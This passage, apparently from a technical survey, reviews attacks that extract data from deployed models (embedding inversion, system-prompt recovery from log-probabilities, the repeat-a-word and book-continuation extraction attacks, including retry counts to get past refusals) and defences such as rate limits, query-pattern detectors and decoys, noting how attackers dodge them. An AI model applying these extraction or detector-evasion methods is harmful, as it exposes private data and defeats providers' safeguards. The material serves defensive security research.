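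Preparing the attack is cheap. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens at $35 in 2023 prices, and their slowest model took about two days to train on four GPUs. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that uses few queries and doesn't require training a separate model for each embedding model. It recovers the key meaning of a text more than its exact wording, but the meaning may be all an attacker wants from a medical record.

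### Recovering a hidden prompt

Language model inversion recovers a prompt from the model's output. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. A user of a web service could send it many queries to recover its system prompt, or an attacker who controls the last machine in a shared computing pipeline might see a single answer to another user's prompt and try to recover the prompt from it.

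The probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) trained a second model, an inverter, to recover the prompt from a list of these probabilities. It also showed that an attacker who sees only text can estimate the probabilities by sending enough queries.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) made the attack much stronger by using the same weakness that exposed the final layer of commercial models. This weakness means that about 4,600 log-probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo contain all the information in the full list of about 100,000. With fewer values to collect at each position, an attacker can cover many positions in the answer, where more clues appear. In one example, the inverter recovered "afraid" from a prompt only when the answer reached the word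 "fear".

Nazir and colleagues recovered 51% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On prompts from outside the inverter's training set, they recovered 60% of programming prompts, up from 17%, but only 13% of prompts from ordinary conversations. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert, with 33% recovered exactly on the main test. System prompts were harder still. Even after additional training on 50 examples, the inverter scored only 51% and 44% on two sets of system prompts by a measure of shared tokens, which is far from exact recovery.

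The 17% for programming prompts came from an attack that used only the model's text output, so withholding log-probabilities would considerably reduce the leak in this test but not eliminate it.

Nazir and colleagues worked with open models, so they didn't have to pay for log-probabilities one query at a time. On a closed model the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, an attacker would need about 147,000 log-probabilities to read 32 positions for one hidden prompt. Training the inverter would take far more, about 147 billion for their training set of 2 million prompts at 16 positions each. A smaller set might be enough, but their inverter performed poorly when trained on one model and used on another, so an attacker can't easily avoid the expense by training on an open model.

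### Text the model has memorised

Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word. Developers train chat models to answer questions instead of continuing documents, which hides much of this memorised text but doesn't remove it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After several hundred repetitions, the model began producing other text, a small fraction of which was copied from its training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the attack made ChatGPT output training data 150 times more often than in normal use.

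Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, went after whole books in August and September 2025. They gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Attempts needed to get past safeguards | Share of the book recovered |
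|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models and each figure comes from one run, so the table is not a fair ranking. It also shows a case unusually favourable to extraction. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open Llama model was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments on books in copyright still recovered 10% or less. Developers have since replaced all four models with newer ones.

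A famous novel appears many times online, and models memorise repeated text more readily. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could extract a private letter that appeared once in the training data.

### Where a query budget helps

The attacks differ greatly in how heavily they use the victim's service. An 80,000-word novel is about 105,000 tokens, so retrieving it in responses of 250 to 1,000 tokens takes roughly 100 to 400 requests, plus any attempts to get past safeguards.

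| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries to the victim's service | Effect of a query budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face from confidence scores | A name and the scores | 115,000 to 64 million per face | Large |
| Face from labels | A name and the labels | More than with equally well-used scores | Slows the attack |
| Missing survey answer | The person's other answers | 2 to 4 | None |
| Text from an embedding | One stolen embedding | None | None |
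| Hidden prompt from probabilities | Log-probabilities | Enough for about 147,000 values per prompt, plus training data | Large |
| Memorised book | Text of the answers | Hundreds to thousands | Small |

An attacker inverting a stolen embedding queries the embedding model, not the database the vector came from. Vec2Text needs at most about 3,200 queries per text, based on 50 rounds with up to 64 candidates each. The attacker can send these from an ordinary account, or run the model locally if its weights are public. A query limit on the victim's database therefore has no effect after the theft. Encrypting the stored embeddings and restricting who can read them are more useful, and Morris and colleagues recommend treating embeddings with the same care as the original text.

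A query budget slows label-only inversion, because the attacker must keep querying the target or at least collect enough labels to train a surrogate. A budget tight enough to hinder extraction of memorised text would also stop a customer from getting help with a long document. Checking output against known protected texts is more promising for memorised text, provided the filter covers the whole conversation rather than each short response separately.

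### Rounding, withholding and noise

A provider can make each answer less informative by rounding confidence scores before returning them. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the face recogniser's scores to steps of 0.05, their attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at steps of 0.1 it produced no image at all. A slight change to one pixel moves the score by much less than the rounding step, so nearly every gradient the attack estimates is zero.

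They did not test an attacker who adapts to the rounding. Such an attacker can recover precision by finding the exact points where a rounded answer flips, as the last section described, and label-only attacks work with even less information. Rounding is still worthwhile because it affects honest users little and forces the attacker to send more queries, which a query budget can limit. For hidden prompts, Nazir and colleagues note that removing logit bias blocks their attack, as it does the attack on the final layer.

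The owner of a document collection can also protect embeddings by adding random noise before sending them to the database. Morris and colleagues replaced each embedding φ(x) with φ(x) + λε, where ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. BLEU measures the overlap between the recovered text and the original on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Noise level λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Recovered text (BLEU) |
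|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise at a level of 0.01 looks like an excellent tradeoff, with a 2% loss in search quality. GTR-base embeddings are vectors with 768 entries and a length of 1, so this noise has a length of about 0.28. At a level of 0.1, the noise is nearly three times as long as the embedding, and search stops working.

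However, Morris and colleagues trained their attack on clean embeddings and acknowledge that training it on noisy ones might recover more. An attacker could also still learn a patient's illness or treatment from a reconstruction with a low BLEU score. The owner should add noise only once to each text's embedding, because an attacker who obtains several copies with fresh noise can average most of it away.

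### Differential privacy

Differential privacy acts on the training instead of the output. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing your record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If δ is negligible and an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that your record was in the training set, the model cannot raise that estimate above e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This guarantee, which no query limit can provide, holds even if the attacker has unlimited queries or a copy of the weights.

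The usual way to achieve this is to cap the influence of each example on every training step and then add random noise. Both measures reduce accuracy. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, Chu and colleagues measured the loss on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with δ at one in 100,000:

| ε | Attacker's highest certainty, starting from 50% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
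| No privacy | 100% | 98.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 90% |

An ε of 8 gives a very weak formal guarantee, although real attacks usually fall well short of the theoretical maximum. Recognising digits is also an easy task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points at ε = 8. The loss is greater for language models. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters and an ε of at most 2, and judged it about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. Google's tests detected no memorisation.

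The guarantee of differential privacy depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a passage that occurs in ten of them gets an ε of up to 20, which is too weak to be meaningful. Differential privacy therefore protects a letter that appears once better than a much-copied novel. It also suits face recognition poorly, because a model has to learn what someone looks like to recognise them. Fredrikson and colleagues considered it an open question whether differential privacy would help against their attack. Private training also does not protect text that users send later, such as prompts and documents for embedding.

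## Rate limits and query budgets

How long a rate limit delays an attacker depends on the limit, the number of queries the attack needs and the number of accounts the attacker can open.

### The token bucket

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a page of the company's documentation for developers, names the algorithm behind its limits, a common one called the token bucket. A "token" here is permission to send one request, not a word fragment, so "credit" is a clearer word for it. The algorithm works like this:

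1. Each account has a bucket that can hold B credits and starts full.
2. New credits flow in at a rate of r per second until the bucket is full again.
3. When a request arrives and the bucket contains a credit, the server removes the credit and answers.
4. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request, usually with error code 429 and often with a time to wait.

If B is 10 and r is 1 per second, a client that has been idle and sends 15 requests at once gets 10 answers and 5 refusals. Three seconds later it can send three more. The algorithm allows short bursts but limits the long-run average rate to r.

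At the start of any period of length T, the bucket contains at most B credits, and at most rT more can flow in before the end. One account can therefore get at most B + rT answers, and k accounts can get at most k(B + rT). An attack that needs N queries takes at least

T = (N/k − B) / r

If an attack needs one million queries, and each account can send 60 a minute and has a bucket of 60 credits, one account needs about 11.6 days. A hundred accounts, sending 10,000 queries each, need about 2.8 hours. With 10,000 accounts the attack takes 40 seconds, because 60 of each account's 100 queries use credits already in its bucket.

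A query budget slows an attacker, but using more accounts shortens the delay. If each account can send 50,000 queries a month, a million queries take 20 months on one account or one month on 20.

### What providers count

Published limits are far looser than 60 requests a minute. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest standard tier 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5, although new customers could start below that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists between 5,000 and 15,000 requests a minute, depending on the customer's tier. Both companies apply their limits per organisation, not per person.

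A one-word label and a long worked solution each count as one request, so providers also limit tokens and spending. The table shows how long each of Anthropic's limits would delay someone collecting a million answers from Opus 5.5 on one account, assuming a new 200-token question and a 1,000-token answer each time. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the answers would cost $20,800.

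| Limit | Lowest standard tier | Highest standard tier |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 4.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Input tokens per minute | 1.7 hours | 20 minutes |
| Output tokens per minute | 42 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Spending per month | 42 months | No delay |

On the lowest tier, the $500 monthly spending cap matters far more than any per-minute limit. It is a query budget measured in dollars, so attackers can send more queries when each one is cheap. A million 100-token questions with 5-token answers would cost $500. The attack that reconstructed hidden reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini used 10,000 queries. At the lengths assumed in the table, the same number of queries to Opus 5.5 would cost $208 and take 25 minutes.

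Google also limits spending in any ten-minute period to $10 for customers on its lowest paid tier and $200 for those on the two higher tiers. Reaching the highest tier takes $1,000 in payments and 30 days from the first payment, so an attacker can't quickly open many top-tier accounts.

DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* describes a cap of 500 simultaneous requests per account for its V4 Pro model. If each answer takes 30 seconds, an account can make 1,000 requests a minute. Requests with shorter answers finish sooner and make room for new ones, so the cap roughly limits computing time.

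A provider can also count only new content toward an input limit. Anthropic does not count most input text that its server has recently processed and can read from a cache. A customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80% of them are cached. This helps a firm that asks a thousand questions about the same long contract. The full limit still applies to clients that send only new text, but this does little to stop distillation, because distillation questions are short and the client reaches the output limit first.

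### Making suspicious queries cost more

Limits on the number of queries treat a thief's query and an honest customer's query the same. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed making clients solve a computational puzzle before they can read the answer. The puzzle requires more computation when a client's queries reveal more about the model.

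The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without running the function. The server sends a random text, and the client has to find an ending that makes the hash of the whole text start with n zeros. This takes about 2ⁿ attempts, so each additional zero doubles the client's work. The server can check the solution by running the function once.

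To set the difficulty, the provider splits its training data among many "teacher" models and has them vote on each query. If they nearly all agree, the answer reveals little about any one part of the data. The measure of agreement is how likely random noise, added to the vote counts, is to change the winner. For two labels with n₁ and n₂ votes, this probability is

½ · erfc((n₁ − n₂) / 2σ)

where erfc is a standard statistical function and σ is the size of the noise. In the tests on handwritten digits there were 250 teachers and σ was 10. A vote of 130 to 120 then gives a probability of 24%, and a vote of 240 to 10 gives practically zero. The system adds up what a client's queries have revealed and compares the total with that of a typical client after the same number of queries. The time needed for the next puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

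These are some of the results for CIFAR-10, where the original model was 95.6% accurate:

| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| Attacker with photographs of other things | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| The same, with more queries | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
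| Attacker with synthetic images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Attacker with the right kind of photographs (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |

The ordinary user waited 23% longer, while the attackers with unrelated photographs waited more than 160 times as long. But a day of one computer's time is little to spend on obtaining a valuable model. The most successful attack, MixMatch, was slowed about as much as the ordinary user because its photographs resembled the training data. It also used 8,000 further photographs for training without asking the model to label them.

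The scheme therefore penalises unfamiliar data more than theft. Dziedzic and colleagues assumed that legitimate users send data similar to the training set, so a hospital with an unusual scanner could have to do as much computation as an attacker. A new account also starts with no query history, so an attacker could spread queries across several accounts. They suggested setting the required computation for each query separately to address this, but left it for future work. They tested only small image classifiers, and training dozens of teacher models would take far more computation for a large language model.

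Other defences make the attacker's queries less useful. *QUEEN* (2024) limits how many of a client's sensitive queries get unaltered answers, and can alter answers beyond that limit so that they train a copy of the model in the wrong direction. Suppose the copy gives an email a 0.6 probability of being spam, and the unaltered answer is 0.9. The altered answer is 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3, which pushes the copy's prediction down as strongly as the unaltered answer would have pushed it up. The provider has to estimate what the copy would predict, and a legitimate customer mistaken for an attacker gets a wrong answer.

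Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, instead try to waste the attacker's query budget. When a client looks suspicious, their system adds a mention of some true but useless topic to its answers, such as an obsolete medical theory. Some extraction software bases its next questions on names in earlier answers, so it uses up queries on these topics. In tests on GPT-4.1 with budgets of 100 to 2,000 queries, this reduced the copies' agreement with the original by a modest 6.2% on average. An attacker who chooses questions in advance is less affected.

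The suspicion score in this system rises with the number of queries in a session. At the published settings, any client whose questions are at least eight tokens long crosses the threshold after using about 36% of the query budget assumed for an attacker. Honest users who send many queries would therefore also get irrelevant remarks in their answers.

### What monitoring cannot catch

All three defences rely on distinguishing suspicious queries from ordinary ones, which, for theoretical reasons, may not always be possible. A defence that judges clients by their queries is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches attackers and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model. For models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, no efficient defence of this kind can be both complete and sound, unless a well-known cryptographic problem is easier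 than cryptographers believe.

That problem is called learning parity with noise. Suppose a friend has a secret string of bits, such as 101. You see random strings, and for each one your friend tells you whether it shares an odd or even number of 1s with the secret. For 110 the answer is "odd", because only the first position has a 1 in both. If all the answers are correct, you can find the secret by solving a set of linear equations. If the answers are occasionally wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to find a long secret.

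An attack called covert learning uses this difficulty to hide its queries. The attacker uses a secret to generate queries that look like an honest client's random ones, and only someone with the secret can work out from the answers what the attacker wanted to know. A defence that blocked these queries but let honest ones through would have to tell the two apart, which would amount to solving the cryptographic problem.

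The theorem assumes the problem is hard even for algorithms with subexponential running time, which is a stronger assumption than usual. It covers decision trees and queries drawn from a simple mathematical distribution, not questions in English. An attack that counts as "efficient" in this theory can need far more queries than a real account could send. The result shows that no general proof of existing detectors' security can cover all models, but not that those detectors fail on language models.

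The theorem doesn't apply to a hard query budget because such a budget isn't complete. A hard budget also cuts off honest clients who need more queries than it allows.

### Limits on outbound data

Rate limits can also slow an intruder who has broken into a provider's systems and wants to copy the weights. If a limit covers all data leaving the servers, the theft takes at least as long as the file size divided by the permitted rate. A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each is one terabyte, which would take about 1,000 days to copy out at one gigabyte a day. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut this to 250 days. Using more machines inside the network doesn't speed up the theft if the limit covers their combined traffic.

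In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold its weights. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of its other security. Slowing the theft helps only if someone notices the traffic and stops it. Anthropic's report on the safeguards presents them as protection against attackers other than states.

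Such a limit can't apply to a model's ordinary answers. One customer using the full output allowance for Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's highest standard tier would receive 2 million tokens a minute, which at about 4 bytes per token is 11.5 gigabytes a day. The provider therefore has to separate answers from other outbound traffic and make sure an intruder can't hide weights in the answers.

Outbound limits also have no real effect on distillation. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 40 megabytes, 1/25,000 the size of a terabyte of weights.

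### Which attacks limits affect, and who else pays

Strict limits work best against attacks that need tens of millions of queries. The slowest successful attack on a face recogniser used 64 million queries, which would take one account two years at 60 a minute but only 11 days at 4,000. The attack on the final layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would take 15 months at the lower limit and a week at the higher one. Limits like those Anthropic and OpenAI publish for language models would therefore only delay attacks that a stricter limit could make impractical.

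Rate limits and query budgets don't stop attacks that fit within ordinary use, such as distilling a single skill or extracting a book the model has memorised. They also don't affect the inversion of stolen embeddings.

For the attacks in between, the number of accounts matters more than the limit on each. Halving the limit doubles the attacker's time, but the attacker can cancel this by doubling the accounts, as real campaigns have done on a large scale. A provider can make accounts harder to obtain by checking identities, or by requiring a payment history and a waiting period before it raises a customer's limits.

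Tight limits are a problem for large customers. If 10,000 employees each ask ten questions in an eight-hour day, their company sends an average of 208 requests a minute. A limit of 60 requests a minute would block more than two-thirds of them.

Even the current limits can interrupt heavy users. OpenAI's *Rate limits* warns customers who send more than a million input tokens a minute not to increase their traffic by more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute takes about an hour and a half. If traffic grows faster, the server may refuse requests even when the customer is within their other limits. An Anthropic customer who reaches the monthly spending cap loses access until the next month unless the company approves a higher cap.

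Competition also makes strict limits hard to maintain. In January 2025, the software developer Willison (2025) noted in *DeepSeek API Docs* that DeepSeek had no rate limit, and he expected high limits to become a selling point. DeepSeek has since introduced its cap on simultaneous requests, but OpenAI and Anthropic have raised their limits. According to Willison, in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, OpenAI raised the lowest paid limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. GPT-6 Astra now starts at 1 million. At the time of the GPT-5 change, Anthropic's highest standard limit was 2 million input tokens a minute, which Opus 5.5 customers now get on the lowest standard tier.

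OpenAI says it limits request rates to prevent misuse such as flooding, share capacity fairly and manage server load. A provider that set its limits low enough to hinder extraction would risk losing its largest customers to competitors.

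## Detecting extraction spread over many accounts

Three Chinese AI companies collected more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. An account limited to 60 requests a minute can send that many in 11 minutes. An office worker who asks a chatbot 30 questions a day sends about as many in a month, so a limit strict enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also stop ordinary customers.

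| Company | Exchanges | Skills it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |

The number of requests per account varied widely around the average. Anthropic links "hundreds" of accounts to Moonshot. If there were fewer than 1,000, they sent an average of more than 3,400 requests each.

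Speed was probably not the main reason for using so many accounts. Under the limits described in the last section, which are newer than the campaigns, a single customer on Anthropic's highest standard tier could collect 16 million 1,000-token answers from Opus 5.5 in about five and a half days. Extra accounts have other uses. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

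Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic's post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with the three companies and cites the campaigns to support export controls on chips.

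In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they allege that the six companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. DeepSeek's share of Anthropic's count, less than 1% of the total, seems small for a core strategy, but the count includes only the accounts that Anthropic found on its own service.

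Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list US models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The agencies date R1 to early 2025, so neither model can have contributed to the original R1. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 later in the year, so the agencies may have given too short a period. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download, so distilling it doesn't require a fraudulent account.

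### Signals that connect accounts

The agencies recommend that US providers detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with other companies. Sharing matters because a single provider sees only part of a campaign. The accused companies spread their requests over providers' own interfaces, cloud platforms and aggregators, which pass requests on to many models. Some aggregators obscure the user's metadata, and the accused companies' software switches to another route when one stops working. Pooling intelligence requires agreed rules on what companies may share.

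A provider can link accounts within its own traffic by their payment methods and the timing of their requests. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic with coordinated timing. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more usage than one person could plausibly generate, because the companies doing the extraction bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

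The content of prompts can also suggest extraction. One prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any analyst might write this, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, producing scores for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts.

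Accounts may also change their behavior at the same time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try new models immediately, so a simultaneous switch is weak evidence of coordination unless the accounts have something else in common.

### PRADA and SEAT

In 2019, before large language models became common, Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA to detect extraction of image classifiers from the queries alone. For each image an account sends, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier image that the classifier put in the same class. Photographs from an ordinary user differ in many unrelated ways, so these distances tend to form a bell curve. Many attack programs of the time made new images by slightly changing old ones, which produced an unusual number of small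 distances. PRADA raises an alarm when the distribution of distances differs too much from a bell curve.

SEAT (2021) looks for those near-copies more directly. It trains a model to give similar embeddings to slightly different versions of the same image, then counts the close pairs among an account's queries and treats an account with too many as suspicious.

The original versions of PRADA and SEAT don't work well on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* reports that PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers. Both methods also examine each account separately, so an attacker can abandon an account before its history becomes suspicious.

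### Comparing windows of traffic

The detector proposed in the 2026 paper looks at a whole window of queries, which can come from one account, a group of accounts or an entire service. It works like this:

1. The provider collects past queries that it trusts to be honest and converts each one into an embedding.
2. It repeatedly draws two windows from this collection and measures how much they differ. The 95th percentile of these differences becomes the alarm threshold.
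3. It collects a window of new queries, 1,500 in the main experiments, and embeds them too.
4. It compares the new window with 20 windows of honest queries and averages the results.
5. If the average exceeds the threshold, it raises an alarm for the whole window.

The measure of difference is called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts with the similarity between two embeddings x and y,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²)

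which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant h sets how quickly the similarity falls, and the detector averages the results for four values of h. For two windows X and Y,

MMD² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.3 between two honest questions, 0.7 between two extraction questions (because they all probe the same skill), and 0.2 between an honest question and an extraction question. Comparing two honest windows then gives 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0, apart from random variation. Comparing an honest window with an attacker's window gives 0.3 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.6.

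Mixing extraction queries with legitimate ones weakens the signal quickly. If extraction queries make up a share ρ of the window, the expected MMD² is 0.6ρ², so halving the share from 10% to 5% cuts it to a quarter, from 0.006 to 0.0015. Larger windows help because they have less random variation. In a test on five of the datasets, with extraction queries making up 5% of each window, the detector caught 1.2% of attacks with windows of 100 queries and 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

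The main experiments used fourteen pairs of attack and honest queries from four extraction methods. The table compares MMD with adapted versions of the older detectors. Mahalanobis distance is a standard measure of how unusual each query is on its own.

| Detector | False alarms on honest windows | Caught at 5% attack queries | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
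| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

A threshold at the 95th percentile would normally produce about 5% false alarms. The measured rate was lower, probably because averaging 20 comparisons removes much of the variation that the threshold allows for. Even so, a service with 100 million requests a day would fill about 67,000 windows and get 200 false alarms.

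In these experiments, the honest queries for three of the four attack methods came from benchmark datasets, such as film reviews and news items. Real customers ask about far more varied subjects, and their interests change, so the provider has to keep updating its collection of honest queries.

Updating the collection creates another problem, because queries from an undetected campaign can get into it. When attack queries made up 1% of the collection, the detector caught 31.0% of windows containing 5% attack queries, compared with 59.7% in the same test with a clean collection. At 10% contamination, the detector treated the mixture as normal, so it missed every window containing 10% attack queries and flagged 93.9% of honest windows.

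An attacker can also choose queries that resemble honest ones. In a test on film reviews, this lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. At shares of 10% and above, the detector still caught every attack.

A real campaign would usually be much less than 5% of a large provider's traffic. MiniMax's 13 million requests, spread over three months, would make up about 0.14% of the traffic of a service that receives 100 million requests a day. The window test is therefore more useful after a provider has grouped accounts by payment method, network or timing. Once linked, three accounts with 670 queries each are enough to fill a window of 1,500.

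### Questions that resemble ordinary use

Liu and colleagues tested MMD, PRADA and SEAT on two of the six attacks in their benchmark. One, plain fine-tuning, took its questions from a fixed pool, 80% of which came from real chatbot conversations. The other, QEDKS, started with three questions and generated 997 more from templates and follow-ups. The researchers divided each attack's 1,000 queries into 20 batches of 50.

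MMD and SEAT each caught all 20 batches from QEDKS, while PRADA caught none. Of the batches from plain fine-tuning, SEAT and PRADA caught one each and MMD caught none. MMD and SEAT raised no false alarms, but the test included only four honest batches, which is little evidence of how often they would wrongly flag real customers.

The small batches made detection harder, but larger ones might not have helped much with plain fine-tuning. If an attacker's questions have the same distribution as honest ones, the expected MMD² is zero at any batch size. This is a practical counterpart to the theoretical limit on monitoring in the last section.

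Attackers can use questions written by real users. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that queries to Moonshot's Kimi models were routed to Claude. Such queries come from people who wanted answers, so a detector that examines only the text may not distinguish them from ordinary use.

A proxy service could also record its customers' conversations and sell them. The buyer would get Claude's answers to natural questions without sending Anthropic a query. Anthropic could still look for signs that accounts belong to the proxy, but it could not tell from the customers' behaviour what later happened to the logs.

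### Altered answers and watermarks

The benchmark's ten defences also include three that alter answers to make them worse training material. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) steers word choice using estimates of what would harm a student model. DOGe retrains the teacher model's final layer for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite each answer before the client receives it. The table gives the student's average accuracy over six benchmarks. The SODA attack trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.

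| Attack | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest drop was 3.5 percentage points, and in two cases the student did slightly better with altered answers. Each attack used only 1,000 queries to a model that doesn't write long reasoning traces, so this is a weak test of Trace Rewriting, which is meant for them.

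Three other defences add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, to the model's answers. The watermark isn't meant to weaken a student model trained on those answers, but the student may inherit the pattern, and the provider can then test a suspected copy for it.

The tests in the benchmark were unreliable. One watermark, Radioactivity, comes with a test that gives a p-value, the probability of finding a pattern as strong as the one observed by chance alone. For students trained with QEDKS, the p-value was about 0.00000003, seemingly overwhelming evidence, whether or not their training data included watermarked answers. For students trained by plain fine-tuning, the test found no convincing evidence in either case.

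The tenth defence, DuFFin, tests a suspected copy on 508 multiple-choice questions and measures how often its answers match the original model's. Two of the three extracted students matched the original less often than all four control models. The control with the highest score, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, comes from the same family as the original, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so a high score may reflect a shared developer more than extraction.

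Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the watermarks by paraphrasing the answers before training, or by translating them into French and back. For Radioactivity, the p-value was 0.309 without rewriting, already too high to count as evidence, and rose to 0.528 after paraphrasing and 0.797 after translation. The student's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.1% with paraphrasing and 48.6% with translation, so an attacker in this test would have done better to train on the original answers. Larger training sets might carry a stronger watermark and make rewriting worthwhile.

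### Decoys and split sessions

Dai and Dong's decoy system, Knowledge Trap, depends on recognising an attacker within one session. Its decoys form a network of 1,500 true but useless topics for each subject area. Every topic leads to three others in the network and never back to useful material. The researchers added a topic only if training a test model on it hardly changed the model's performance.

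The system starts mentioning decoys when a session's suspicion score exceeds 0.6. In the published settings, every query gets 0.2, a question of at least eight tokens adds 0.15, and words such as "define" or "explain" can add at most 0.15. The rest of the score is 0.7 times the share of the assumed query budget that the client has used, capped at 0.35.

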